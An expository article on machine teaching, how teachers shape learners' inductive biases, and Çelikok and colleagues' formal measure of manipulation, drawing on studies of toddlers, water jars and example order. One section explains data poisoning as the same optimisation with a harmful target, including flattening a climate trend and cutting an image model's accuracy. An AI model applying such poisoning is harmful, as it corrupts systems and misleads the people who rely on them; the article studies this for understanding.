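# Manipulative Teaching and Teaching to Learn: How a Teacher Shapes a Learner's Biases, and How to Judge It

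## Teachers, learners and inductive bias

In this literature, a learner is any person or program that turns data into a general conclusion, called a model, and a teacher is whoever chooses the data. Manipulative teaching gets its result by controlling which data the learner sees, without changing the learner's habits of reasoning. Teaching to learn improves those habits, so that the learner does well on later tasks after the teacher has gone. Çelikok, Murena and Kaski drew this distinction in *Teaching to Learn* (2023) and gave it a mathematical form meant to cover both human students and learning algorithms. The underlying worry is an old one in education, but their version comes from machine learning, where a researcher can write down exactly what the learner does with its data and what the teacher wants.

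### Two readings of the same blocks

*Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) gives a small example of why a learner's bias matters. The task is to work out which blocks stay put on a table, after seeing a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. A learner that favours size and colour concludes that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. Another looks only at shape and concludes that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both rules fit both blocks, but they give different predictions for a small blue sphere. The first learner predicts that it will stay and the second, correctly, that it will roll, though nothing in the two examples favoured the second learner's rule.

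A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one conclusion over another that fits the same data equally well. "Bias" is not a criticism here. The definition goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts his 1980 argument that agreement with the observed cases is never enough to choose among generalisations. A learner that did not go beyond its data could repeat what happened to the first two blocks but could not predict what would happen to a third. Mitchell's list of useful biases, which is close to a list of what a good education supplies, includes knowledge of the domain, knowledge of where the data came from, a preference for simplicity, and analogy with things learned before.

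Gordon and desJardins distinguish bias in the language a learner uses to state its conclusions from bias in the order in which it searches through them. Bias in the language can do more damage. A poor search order may only slow the learner down or leave it stuck on a mediocre rule, but if the right rule about blocks depends on shape, a learner with no term for shape will never state it, however many blocks it sees. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) called this a fundamental difficulty for any learner with a fixed language, and proposed a framework for extending the language automatically.

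No bias is best for all purposes. Gordon and desJardins cite the "no-free-lunch" theorems, under which all learners have the same average performance when every possible problem is weighted equally. A bias is good or bad relative to the problems the learner will meet, so anyone who claims to have improved a learner's biases is also making a claim about its future tasks.

### Teaching as a two-level problem

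Machine teaching is the mathematical study of choosing data so that a known learner reaches a chosen conclusion at least cost. Ordinary machine learning starts from a dataset and looks for a model. Machine teaching starts from the model and looks for a dataset. The reason to bother, when the teacher already has the answer, is that there may be no other way to hand it over. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the case of a geologist who can sort igneous from sedimentary rock but cannot put that ability straight into a student's head, and so has to pick rock samples to show. They write the general problem on two levels:

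$$\min_{D}\ \text{Risk}(\theta_D) + \eta\,\text{Cost}(D), \qquad \text{where } \theta_D = \text{Learn}(D)$$

Here $D$ is the dataset the teacher picks, and Learn is the learner's algorithm, which turns $D$ into a model $\theta_D$. Risk measures how unsatisfactory that model is to the teacher, for instance its distance from the target model $\theta^*$, the conclusion the teacher wants. Cost measures the teacher's effort, often just the number of examples, and $\eta$ sets how much effort counts relative to accuracy. The learner solves the lower-level problem, treating $D$ as it would any other dataset. The teacher solves the upper-level problem and can influence the learner only through $D$.

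The standard illustration is a threshold on a line. Every point between 0 and 1 is labelled negative if it is below an unknown cut-off and positive otherwise, and the learner must find the cut-off to within an error $\epsilon$.

- A learner that receives random labelled points knows only that the cut-off lies between its highest negative and its lowest positive. With $n$ points the typical gap is about $1/n$, so it needs roughly $1/\epsilon$ of them, or about 1,000 for an error of 0.001.
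- A learner that chooses which points to ask about can halve the remaining interval each time. It needs roughly $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ questions, about 10 for the same error.
- A teacher who knows the cut-off shows one negative and one positive point, at most $\epsilon$ apart, on either side of it. Two examples suffice however small $\epsilon$ is.

A learner that asks its own questions cannot do much better than halving the remaining possibilities each time. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) explains that the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information on average. A teacher who already knows the target does not have this limit. The two examples convey so much because the teacher used its knowledge of the target to choose where to place them. The size of the smallest sufficient set of examples is called the teaching dimension.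 In *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, Liu and Li (2026) trace this measure to work by Goldman and Kearns in 1995.

Two borderline points are enough only for a learner whose bias already determines which line to look along. In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu had 31 people use photo cards to teach a robot which everyday objects a person can pick up with one hand. The robot learned nothing, as the experiment was about the teachers. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, five with some other object, and none at or near the boundary.

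Khan and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been right to teach with extreme objects, if they assumed that the robot notices many features of each object. They model a learner that picks at random among all the single-feature rules that still fit. Two borderline objects leave only a narrow range of possible cut-offs for graspability, but a wide range for weight, colour or any other feature on which they happen to differ. The learner will therefore probably settle on an irrelevant feature, and its error on new objects stays near one half, no better than guessing. Two extreme objects leave the graspability cut-off uncertain but make the learner more likely to choose the right feature. If there is one irrelevant feature, and the two extreme objects differ on it by a third of its range, the formula gives an error of about 31%.

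The best training examples also depend on the learner's memory. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014), Patil, Zhu and colleagues computed training sets for a model that sorts lines by length, comparing each new line with examples it retrieves from memory. With practically unlimited retrieval, examples clumped near the boundary between categories worked as well as examples clumped far from it. Both had a predicted error of 21.6%, the lowest possible on that task. With limited retrieval, fitted to human data, the predicted error was 24.5% for the far examples. For the near ones it was 39.7%, worse than the 33.2% average for random examples. When the researchers trained 600 people on the various sets, people did best with the data chosen for the limited learner.

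So a teacher needs a model of the learner, and an accurate model can lead the teacher to show false examples. Zhu and colleagues consider teaching a straight line through the origin. Suppose its slope is 2. A learner that uses ordinary least squares gets the slope from a single true point, such as $x = 1$, $y = 2$. A learner that uses ridge regression, a method that pulls its estimates towards zero, computes $xy/(x^2+\lambda)$ from one point, so with $\lambda = 1$ it gets a slope of 1 from the same point. To teach this learner a slope of 2 with a point at $x = 1$, the teacher must show $y = 4$, which is false. An honest teacher can only come close, for example with the true point $x = 10$, $y = 20$, from which the learner gets about 1.98. Zhu and colleagues distinguish honest teachers from lying ones, and remark that lying in education "may raise ethical questions".

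### The same problem with a harmful target

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a learning system's training data so that the system learns a model that suits the attacker. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, formulated this as a two-level problem, the same as the one above. The attacker picks the data, and the victim's algorithm turns it into a model. The attacker's score combines that model's distance from a target model with the effort of tampering. Mei and Zhu note "a direct mapping from teacher to attacker".

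One of their demonstrations uses the number of days Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the true record falls by 0.1 days a year, or ten days over the century, a sign of warming. The fictitious attacker wants to flatten the line with as little effort as possible. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack shifts values across the whole record, whereas if it is the sum of their absolute sizes, the best attack makes one large change, to a year at the end. In both cases the trend disappears even though the learner runs its usual procedure correctly.

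The effort term does not fundamentally distinguish an attacker from a teacher, because it is a setting within one general problem. The teacher in the threshold example counts examples, while the attacker counts departures from the original data in order to escape notice. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) treats poisoning as steering a system towards a chosen state, and mentions in passing that the same treatment applies to machine teaching and personalised education.

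The overlap also holds in practice. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, built a method that calculates how a small change to the training set-up, including the choice of data, would alter the finished model. They used it to select training data that improved an image-and-text model and a small language model. With the same procedure but a different objective, they poisoned the data for CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition test, and cut a network's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered accuracy only to 91%.

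The use of false data does not distinguish an attacker from a teacher either. The ridge-regression teacher uses a false point to lead the learner to a true conclusion, and an attacker can lead a learner to a false one just by deleting some true records. For example, leaving out enough of the recent years with little ice would also flatten the lake's trend. The optimisation takes the target as given and has no term for whether it is true or good for the learner, so the mathematics of machine teaching alone is not enough to distinguish a teacher from an attacker.

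### Learners whose biases can change

All the learners so far have had fixed biases, and this limits what a teacher can do for them. Suppose a teacher shows the colour-minded learner the small blue sphere rolling off the table. The learner has to give up its rule, because it has now seen small blue blocks of both kinds and only shape tells them apart. It reaches the right conclusion about blocks. But if its preference for colour is fixed, it will try colour first on the next problem too, and the teacher will have to give it another well-chosen example.

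Gordon and desJardins call a bias static if it stays fixed once learning begins and dynamic if it can change during learning. Early machine-learning systems had only static biases, and interest in dynamic biases grew from about 1986. A learner can also acquire a bias from a family of related tasks. Baxter (2019), in *Learning Model Bias*, gives the example of recognising characters. Ignoring small shifts and rotations of the image helps with every character, so what a learner picks up from some characters helps it recognise the rest. Learners built to use many tasks to improve how they learn the next one are called meta-learners, and people learn this way too.

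Conventional machine teaching leaves such learners out, and Çelikok and colleagues set out to include them. They define a learner's internal state as its current biases together with the procedure by which it turns data into a conclusion, and they let the teacher's actions change this state. A tutoring action is any action that can change it, such as explaining a concept.

In their running example, a software assistant helps someone build a linear regression, a model that predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables. The user wants to predict the outcome and to know which variables matter and how. Some of the variables are collinear, meaning they are near-duplicates of one another, as floor area in square metres and in square feet would be in a model of house prices. Once one duplicate is in the model, the others add nothing and make the weights meaningless. If two identical columns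 have a joint effect of 3, weights of 3 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 0 and 3, or 100 and −97.

An expert statistician knows this, so the assistant can simply lay out all the facts. But this user thinks all the duplicates belong in the model, because each correlates strongly with the outcome, and may well reject the assistant's advice to leave some out. A chart or a short justification will not convince the user, because understanding it takes the concept that the user lacks.

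The assistant can avoid the problem by never suggesting more than one variable from each group of duplicates. The user then builds a good model with little effort on either side. Machine teaching usually judges a policy by the final model and the effort needed to reach it, and by that standard this policy is the best. But the user would have built a different model from the full dataset, and will go wrong on the next dataset unless the assistant filters that one too. The assistant could instead explain collinearity, which takes more effort and may not succeed at the first attempt. If there are many such concepts, the assistant cannot explain them all, so it also has to infer from the user's choices which ones the user is missing. If the user understands the explanation, they can look at every variable in this dataset and the next and choose sensibly.

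Both policies can produce the same regression at the time, so we cannot tell from it which one the assistant followed. Selecting data is not in itself evidence of manipulation. The threshold teacher shows only two of a thousand possible points, but the learner would have reached nearly the same cut-off from all of them. To judge a teacher, we have to ask whether it controlled the result by controlling the data, and whether the learner can now do without the teacher.

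## Working out how a sequence of examples changes a learner's biases

Whether a learner can do without its teacher depends on the biases it has when the lesson ends. So to judge the teacher, we first need to describe which conclusions the learner prefers at the start and what kinds of experience change that preference. Examples can change it without explanation, because the learner can learn from each one about that case and about what cases of that kind tend to be like.

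### Bags of marbles

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the two levels in 1955 with bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones, then draws one black marble from a new bag. One marble would normally be weak evidence about the rest, but after the earlier bags they can reasonably conclude that the whole bag is black. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, use Goodman's word "overhypothesis" for abstract knowledge that determines which specific hypotheses a learner considers. "Every bag is one colour" is an overhypothesis. It is also an inductive bias, because it makes the learner prefer "all black" to "mixed" when the one marble fits both.

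Suppose a learner considers only two rules about the stack. Rule U is that every bag holds marbles of one colour, with black and white bags equally common. Rule M is that each marble is black or white by the toss of a fair coin. The learner gives the rules odds of 1 to 1 and takes whatever it sees to be a random draw. (A learner who suspected that someone had picked the bags would have to reckon differently.) Two marbles from the same bag always match under U, and match half the time under M, so every matching pair doubles the odds for U. After five bags with a matching pair from each, the odds are

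$$\frac{P(U)}{P(M)} = 1 \times 2^5 = 32.$$

The learner now draws one black marble from a sixth bag. Both rules gave black a probability of one half, so the odds stay at 32 to 1. The next marble from that bag is certain to be black under U and has an even chance under M, so the learner expects black with probability

$$\frac{32}{33}\times 1 + \frac{1}{33}\times\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.985.$$

Without the first five bags, the answer would have been 0.75. The learner had seen only one marble from the sixth bag. The earlier bags changed what it infers from one marble, which is a change of bias.

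A single mixed pair has the opposite effect. It is impossible under U, so the learner drops U, expects the next marble to be black with probability 0.5, and never returns to U however many matching pairs follow. The learner reacts this strongly because it has only two rules to choose from. Suppose a second learner also has a third rule, that nine bags in ten are uniform and the rest follow the coin, and starts by treating all three as equally likely. After five matching pairs and one mixed pair, it still expects the second marble from a new bag to match the first with probability of about 0.82. Two learners can therefore form very different biases from the same six bags because one has a rule that the other lacks.

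The list of rules also affects which examples teach best. If the learner considers only U and M, ten black marbles from one bag give odds of 512 to 1, while five matching pairs give only 32 to 1. For the learner that Kemp and colleagues describe, concentrating on one bag is a poor way to teach. It allows each bag its own proportion of black marbles, and it estimates both those proportions and how uniform bags tend to be in general. A long run of black from one bag mostly teaches it about that bag. In their simulations with 64 marbles, 32 draws from each of two bags left the learner sure of those two bags and unsure of the rest. One draw from each of 64 bags taught it nothing about uniformity, because one marble can't show whether the marbles in a bag match. Two draws from each of 32 bags worked best.

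Kemp and colleagues also compared this learner with one that cannot revise its general expectations. Both were given twenty bags, ten containing only black marbles and ten containing none, and then one black marble from a new bag. The expected share of black marbles in the new bag was 0.99 for the learner that can revise its expectations and 0.75 for the other. People behave more like the learner that can revise. In a 1983 study by Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe was brown but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, often explaining that members of a tribe share a skin colour but vary in weight.

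A learner can also pick up a general pattern before it learns the specific cases. After seeing 32 pairs, 22 of them mixed, the learner is fairly sure that bags in this stack are mixed but still unsure what any one bag contains. A lesson may therefore shift a learner's biases well before the learner can answer questions about the individual cases in it.

### Toddlers and the names of objects

By the age of two, children who hear a new name for an object tend to extend it to objects of the same shape more readily than to objects of the same colour or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tested whether children acquire this bias from the names they have already learned.

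Their first experiment had 16 children aged 17 months, when children do not yet systematically extend names by shape. Eight came to seven weekly play sessions, where an experimenter taught them four invented names, such as "zup" and "dax". Each name went with two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. Halfway through playing with each pair, the experimenter brought out an object of another shape and said, for example, that it was not a zup. The other eight children had no training.

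All 16 children then took two tests in which they chose among three objects, so guessing would give 33%. In the first test, the experimenter named one of the training objects and asked for another with the same name. The trained children picked the object of matching shape 88% of the time, and the untrained children 36%. The second test used new names and new objects, and the trained children still chose by shape 70% of the time, against 34% for the untrained children. In terms of the marble example, the first test measured what the children knew about particular bags, and the second measured what they expected of a new bag.

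The effect also seems to have extended outside the laboratory. Over eight weeks, the trained children gained an average of 41.4 object names and the untrained children 13.8, according to a checklist their parents filled in. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned. But the trained children's parents had sat in on the sessions, and might have named more things at home as a result.

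A second experiment dealt with this possibility. Three groups of eight children attended six weekly sessions. The first group repeated the original training. The second heard as many names for the same objects, but the experimenter had re-paired the objects so that two names went with a colour and two with a texture. The third played with the same-shape pairs and heard no names. Each group learned the categories it had met, extending them correctly on 62% to 67% of trials. With new names and new objects, only the first group favoured shape, choosing it on 65% of trials, compared with 34% and 32% in the other two groups. Children in the first group also learned object names outside the laboratory faster than the other children did.

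Each group had only eight children, and the vocabulary figures come from parents' reports. The comparison with the re-paired objects is still informative, because those children heard names used correctly and learned them about as well as the first group, yet acquired no general expectation about names. Testing only the taught words would not have revealed this difference.

Kemp and colleagues' model reproduces the main result and shows why two objects in each of four categories were enough. It is harder to explain why the children who heard no names didn't acquire the bias, because the model predicts that they should have if they understood which objects belonged together. Names may have a special role in this kind of learning, or the children may never have taken the matching objects to be things of one kind. Either way, knowing which objects a child saw is not enough to predict what the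 child will learn from them.

Some biases are easier to instil than others. Kemp and colleagues describe a related study by Samuelson, who tried to teach one group of children to extend names by shape and another by material. Only the shape training worked. Smith and colleagues expected that children could learn other regularities with the right training, but that this would speed up their learning of real words only if those words followed the same regularity. Shape training helped because most of the nouns that young English-speaking children learn group objects by shape. In a language whose early nouns grouped objects by material, the same training might have slowed the children's learning.

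### A habit from the water jars

Abraham Luchins published experiments in 1942 in which practice on correctly solved problems made people worse at spotting an easy solution. Participants had to measure out a set amount of water with three jars, A, B and C. In one practice problem, given in the encyclopedia article *Einstellung Effect*, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 6 = 100. One group did five practice problems that could all be solved with this formula, B − A − 2C, before the test problems. A control group went straight to the test.

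Some test problems also had an easier solution. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18, for instance, the old formula works (39 − 15 − 2 × 3 = 18), but so does adding A and C (15 + 3 = 18). According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), the control group found the short solution at once, whereas people who had done the practice problems tended to repeat the long one. Psychologists use the German word *Einstellung* for this readiness to apply a familiar method.

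The practice had changed which solutions people considered first. They were still able to find the simple solution, since everyone in the experiment could add two numbers. In Gordon and desJardins's terms, this was a bias in search order, and a prompt may be enough to correct it. When Luchins told his subjects "Don't be blind", more than half found the easier solution.

A prompt did not help everybody, though. Binz and Schulz (2021) note that Luchins tried various conditions that might alter the effect, including telling people to pay more attention. In a 1950 paper whose text Psychology Software Tools reproduces, Luchins and a co-author concluded that attempts to prevent or weaken the habit had, on the whole, been quite ineffective. Crooks and McNeil (2009) report in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* that people who do more of the practice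 problems do worse afterwards. The setting may also matter. *Einstellung defused* compares people who used real jars at a sink with people who had no jars to handle, and, as its title suggests, the habit was weaker with real jars.

People with the habit were not obviously reasoning badly. After five problems with the same solution, it makes sense to try that solution on the sixth, and as long as it works the only drawback is some extra pouring. The habit does more harm if the later problems are unlike the practice ones. Luchins accepted that habits are useful but thought them dangerous when the person no longer controls them. It matters for judging a teacher that Luchins produced the habit using only sound problems and correct solutions. The habit came from the run of practice problems, which included none where looking for another solution would have helped.

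### The same examples in two orders

The marble learner multiplies its odds by a factor for each pair it sees, so the order of the pairs doesn't change the result. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley found that order can matter a great deal when people learn (*A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, 2023). A judge may therefore need to know the order of the examples as well as the examples themselves.

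Their participants watched animations in which a "magic egg" touched a stick and changed the number of segments in it. Eggs had stripes and spots, and the hidden rule was

$$\text{new length} = (\text{stripes} \times \text{old length}) - \text{spots}.$$

Everyone saw six examples, in two batches of three. After each batch, they wrote down their best guess at the rule and predicted what would happen in eight new cases. The first batch stayed on the screen during the second, so by the end everyone could see the same six examples. One group began with three examples that involved only stripes, from which they could work out that stripes multiply. Another group saw the batches in the opposite order, starting with the complicated cases.

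| Result | Stripes first | Complicated cases first |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated guess after three examples | 31.7% | 89% |
| Correct rule stated after all six | 37.8% | 6% |
| Predictions that matched the rule after all six | 44.7% | 22.6% |

Guessing would have scored about 6% on the predictions. Individuals varied widely within both groups, so these averages are a poor guide to what any one person would do. Among people who had worked out from the first batch that one feature multiplies, 79% went on to state the full rule.

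Zhao and colleagues explain this with a model of a learner that can search through only a few ideas at a time. When an idea works, the learner stores it and can reuse it as a single building block. Once the learner has stored "stripes times length", it can reach the full rule in one more step. A learner who starts with the complicated cases has no such block and makes up something elaborate. Half of the people who had written a complicated guess after the first batch kept it or made it more complicated when they saw the simpler examples.

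The right rule used only multiplication and subtraction, so people in both groups could have understood it. Kemp and colleagues distinguish two senses of "hypothesis space": every hypothesis a learner could arrive at given some stream of examples, and the hypotheses the learner is currently considering. The order of the examples affected which hypotheses people were considering.

Another experiment comes even closer to the definition of inductive bias. The first batch again showed that stripes multiply. In the second batch every egg had exactly one stripe, which left it open whether to multiply before or after subtracting the spots. For a stick of three segments and an egg with two stripes and one spot, multiplying first gives 5 and subtracting first gives 4, but both rules fitted all six examples. About a quarter of participants multiplied first, and only one person subtracted first. In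 follow-up experiments, the researchers swapped the batches, so people learned about subtraction before multiplication. Only 8.7% then stated the multiply-first rule, compared with 25.4% with the original order. The order of the batches changed how often people chose a particular rule over others that fitted equally well.

Recent work suggests that people also form expectations about the lessons to come. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) had people build patterns on a 10-by-10 grid from a few simple shapes and operations. Participants could save any piece they made and reuse it later. The saved pieces are unusually direct evidence of what a person considers worth reusing.

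Thirty people worked through 14 patterns, each extending an earlier one. Another thirty worked through 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in each group shared a hidden component, but there was no short way to make one from another. An algorithm that saves whatever would have shortened its past solutions should do well on the first sequence and badly on the second, because the hidden component helps mainly with later patterns. People completed 92% of the patterns in the first sequence and 82% in the second. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that what people saved reflected the hidden structure of the sequence, and that neither past usefulness nor a general preference for regular shapes explains it.

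Their argument relies mostly on ruling out rival models, because they don't specify how people predict the coming tasks. They also pool the pieces that participants saved most often, which shows what the group tended to do but may not describe each person. But if they are right, a learner treats a sequence of tasks as evidence of what it will face next, and adapts to it. A teacher who sets a narrow range of tasks may then be preparing the learner for more of that teacher's tasks, even though the learner will face different ones later.

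### Writing the learner down

*Teaching to Learn* supplies a notation that covers all these learners. Çelikok and colleagues write the internal state as a pair, $z = (f, \text{Alg})$. The function $f$ gives each possible model a score, and so puts the models in order of preference. Alg is the procedure that combines this preference with a dataset to produce a model. At each step $t$ the teacher takes an action $a_t$, the learner makes a response $b_t$, and the next internal state follows with probability

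$$p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, b_t).$$

For the marble learner, $f$ comes from the odds on U, Alg is Bayes' rule, and the transitions are deterministic. For example, a matching pair changes the learner's odds from 4:1 to 8:1.

In the regression example, where an assistant suggests variables to a user, the preference is a weighted sum,

$$f = w_1 c_{\text{out}} + w_2 c_{\text{in}},$$

where $c_{\text{out}}$ is the strength of the suggested variable's correlation with the outcome, and $c_{\text{in}}$ is its strongest correlation with any variable already in the model. The user accepts the suggestion with probability $1/(1+e^{-f})$. For a user who has not grasped collinearity, $w_2$ is zero. For one who has, it is negative. Suppose $w_1$ is 4, and the assistant offers a near-duplicate with $c_{\text{out}} = 0.8$ and $c_{\text{in}} = 0.9$. The first user accepts it with probability 0.96. If $w_2$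 is −5, the second accepts it with probability 0.21.

Only a tutoring action, not a suggestion of variables, can turn the first kind of user into the second. It works with probability $\eta$, which is 0.5 in most of the simulations, so at least one of two attempts succeeds 75% of the time. A user who has grasped the concept never loses it. Çelikok and colleagues build here on Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that tutoring software uses to estimate from a student's answers whether the student has mastered a skill.

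The human experiments conflict with both simplifications. Toddlers acquired a bias from well-chosen objects and names, with no explanation of the principle, and people who practised with water jars moved to a state that was worse for later problems. The framework can accommodate this, because a tutoring action need not be an explanation. For example, choosing a meta-learner's next task is a tutoring action. But someone who copied the regression example's transitions to judge a human teacher would be assuming that selecting examples cannot change a person's biases.

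To apply the notation to a real learner, a judge has to decide which internal states are possible. The third rule about marbles showed how much can depend on this choice. In the 2020 version of their paper, Çelikok and colleagues call the design of learner types and transitions "partially open" and suggest that designers could tailor them by hand or estimate them from recorded interactions. They also warn that a wrong choice can do harm, since advice that looks innocent may then have unexpected effects.

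The judge also needs a model of how the learner moves from one state to another. The 2020 version assumes that the teacher knows the general form of the transition probabilities, which can depend on the whole history of the interaction. In the 2023 version, they depend on the present state, the teacher's action and the learner's response. This can represent order effects only if the state description includes whatever the learner has stored. For example, two of Zhao and colleagues' participants might give the same wrong answer halfway through, while only one has "stripes times length" ready for use.

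Whether a belief counts as a bias or a conclusion depends on the task. "Every bag is one colour" is part of the internal state when a learner is guessing the colour of the next marble, but it is the answer when the task is to describe the whole stack. Kemp and colleagues point out that the levels can continue upwards, with expectations about bags, then about stacks of bags, and that the modeller must always supply the top one. A workable convention is to fix the task first and assign to the internal state whatever the learner will carry over to other tasks.

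Finally, the judge, like the teacher, can only infer the learner's internal state from their responses. If both kinds of regression user are equally likely at the start, and this user accepts the near-duplicate above, the probability that they do not understand collinearity rises from 50% to about 82%. The inference assumes that users accept what they think belongs in the model, so it fails for someone who accepts suggestions out of trust or politeness. It also requires the assistant to offer a near-duplicate. If the assistant suggests only unrelated variables, $c_{\text{in}}$ stays near zero and both kinds of user respond in much the same way, so the record of the lesson contains almost no evidence about whether the user understands collinearity.

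## Measuring manipulation against what the learner would conclude from all the data

Even a judge who knew exactly what the user understands would still need a way to say how much difference the teacher made. Çelikok and colleagues do this by comparing two models. One is the model the learner holds at the end of teaching, $\theta_\tau$. The other is the model the same learner would infer from the whole dataset $D$ with no teacher, $\theta_\ell = \text{Alg}(D; f, \Theta)$, where $\Theta$ is the set of possible models. Their Definition 1 makes the manipulation level the distance between the two:

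$$\text{Manip}(z, D, \theta_\tau) = d(\theta_\ell, \theta_\tau).$$

The choice of $d$ is open. It must never be negative, and it must be zero exactly when the two models are the same.

Definition 1 compares what the learner believes after the lesson with what they would conclude from all the data, so whatever they would have worked out anyway does not count against the teacher. Comparing their beliefs before and after the lesson would be simpler, but it would mistake ordinary learning for manipulation. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good for them, as when a reader learns something from the news.

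### Five variables for house prices

Suppose a user wants to model house prices and has five variables: the age of the house, its distance from the station, and its floor area as measured by a surveyor, an agent and the seller. Age and distance are independent of each other and of the area, while the three area figures are nearly identical. All five variables correlate strongly with price. The best model uses only age, distance and one of the area figures. A naive user, who does not understand collinearity, includes all five variables if they see all five.

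We can write each model as five digits, one per variable, with 1 if the variable is in the model and 0 if it is not. The naive user's own model is 11111. If the assistant shows age, distance and only the surveyor's figure, the user ends up with 11100, which is a best model. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ. It is 2 here, so the manipulation level is 2.

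Other selections give other levels:

| What the naive user sees | Resulting model | Manipulation level | Distance from 11100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, distance, one area figure | 11100 | 2 | 0 |
| Age, distance, two area figures | 11110 | 1 | 1 |
| All five variables | 11111 | 0 | 2 |
| Three area figures only | 00111 | 2 | 4 |

An assistant that hides age and distance ruins the model, yet it has the same manipulation level as the assistant that produces the best one. The level doesn't show whether the teacher made the model better or worse. Çelikok and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much the teacher has influenced the outcome, which is a better description than the name.

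Carroll and colleagues discuss four things that might make an influence manipulative: the system's incentives, its intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Definition 1 includes none of them. They argue, for instance, that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. A user who asks the assistant to show just one variable from each group of duplicates has agreed to the selection, but the level is still 2. A high level is therefore a reason to look more closely at a teacher, but it does not prove that the teacher is manipulative.

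### Enlightened states

Under Definition 2, a learner's internal state $z$ is enlightened for a dataset $D$ toward a model $\theta$ if its manipulation level is zero, $\text{Manip}(z, D, \theta) = 0$, which means that the learner would reach $\theta$ from $D$ alone. Çelikok and colleagues took the word from Immanuel Kant, who in 1784 defined enlightenment as overcoming the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance.

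"Enlightened" always refers to a particular dataset and a particular model. The naive user is enlightened toward the five-variable model because that is the model they would build alone. Being enlightened toward a model is an achievement only if the model is good.

A learner that ignores data reaches the same conclusion whatever anyone shows it, so its manipulation level is always zero. Çelikok and colleagues exclude such learners as unrealistic. That is reasonable for a regression program, but some people almost ignore data on some subjects, and a low manipulation level for one of them may only mean that no data would have changed their conclusion.

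### If the learner's state never becomes enlightened

In Proposition 1, Çelikok and colleagues consider a learner who does not start in an enlightened state toward the target $\theta^*$ and has no chance of reaching one during the lesson. They conclude that the teacher must either manipulate the learner or accept a suboptimal result.

Because the learner is not enlightened, the model they would infer alone, $\theta_\ell$, differs from the target. The lesson ends with a single model, which cannot equal both. If that model is the target, it differs from $\theta_\ell$, so the manipulation level is above zero. If it is $\theta_\ell$, the lesson misses the target. The final model may also differ from both, like the four-variable model in the table.

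With Hamming distance we can say more, because going from one model to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly:

$$d(\theta_\ell, \theta_\tau) + d(\theta_\tau, \theta^*) \ge d(\theta_\ell, \theta^*).$$

For the naive user, the right-hand side is 2, so the manipulation level and the error add up to at least 2. Showing more of the area figures reduces one only by increasing the other.

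The proposition as printed is weaker than this. Its manipulation clause, $\text{Manip}(z_t, D, \theta^*) > 0$, compares the learner's unaided conclusion with the target and leaves out the model that the lesson produced. By Definition 2, this inequality means that the learner is not enlightened toward the target, which the proposition has already assumed. The clause is therefore true whatever the teacher does, even if the teacher shows all five variables and has no influence. Çelikok and colleagues' gloss, that the teacher is "either being manipulative or being sub-optimal", shows that the intended comparison is between the learner's unaided conclusion and $\theta_t$, the model the learner actually holds at time $t$.

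Once we make that correction, we also need to change the clause about suboptimal results. It applies only if the learner had some chance of reaching a better model. But a naive user who sees all five variables and is certain to take them all has no such chance under that teaching plan. For the short argument, it is enough that the result misses the target.

The result covers only learners who have no chance of becoming enlightened. Çelikok and colleagues apply it to conventional machine teaching, which assumes that the learner's biases are fixed. The result therefore does not imply that every teacher who only selects examples must manipulate or fail. The toddlers in Smith and colleagues' study acquired a new bias from well-chosen objects and their names, so selecting examples could lead them to an enlightened state.

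### If an enlightened state is within reach

Proposition 2 covers the opposite case, in which some teaching policy takes the learner from the initial state to an enlightened one with probability $p^*$. Then there is a policy under which, with probability at least $p^*$, the learner ends with the target model and the manipulation level is zero. The teacher can first enlighten the learner and then show all the data, from which the learner infers the target without further help. This assumes that the learner stays enlightened for the rest of the lesson, as in the regression example, where users never forget collinearity.

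If the assistant makes two attempts to explain collinearity to the house-price user, and each has a 50% chance of success, then $p^*$ is 0.75. A user who understands the explanation can see all five variables and still keep only one area figure. The manipulation level is then zero because it is measured from the user's state at the end of the lesson; measured from the naive state at the start, the same model would still be at level 2. Proposition 1 still applies to the quarter of users who understand neither attempt. Proposition 2 also ignores the time and effort the explanations take.

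Corollary 1 extends the result to a new task. If the learner's state is enlightened for each of two datasets toward that dataset's target, the learner can solve both tasks alone. This follows directly from Definition 2, so we can't use the corollary to judge how likely a state is to work for both tasks.

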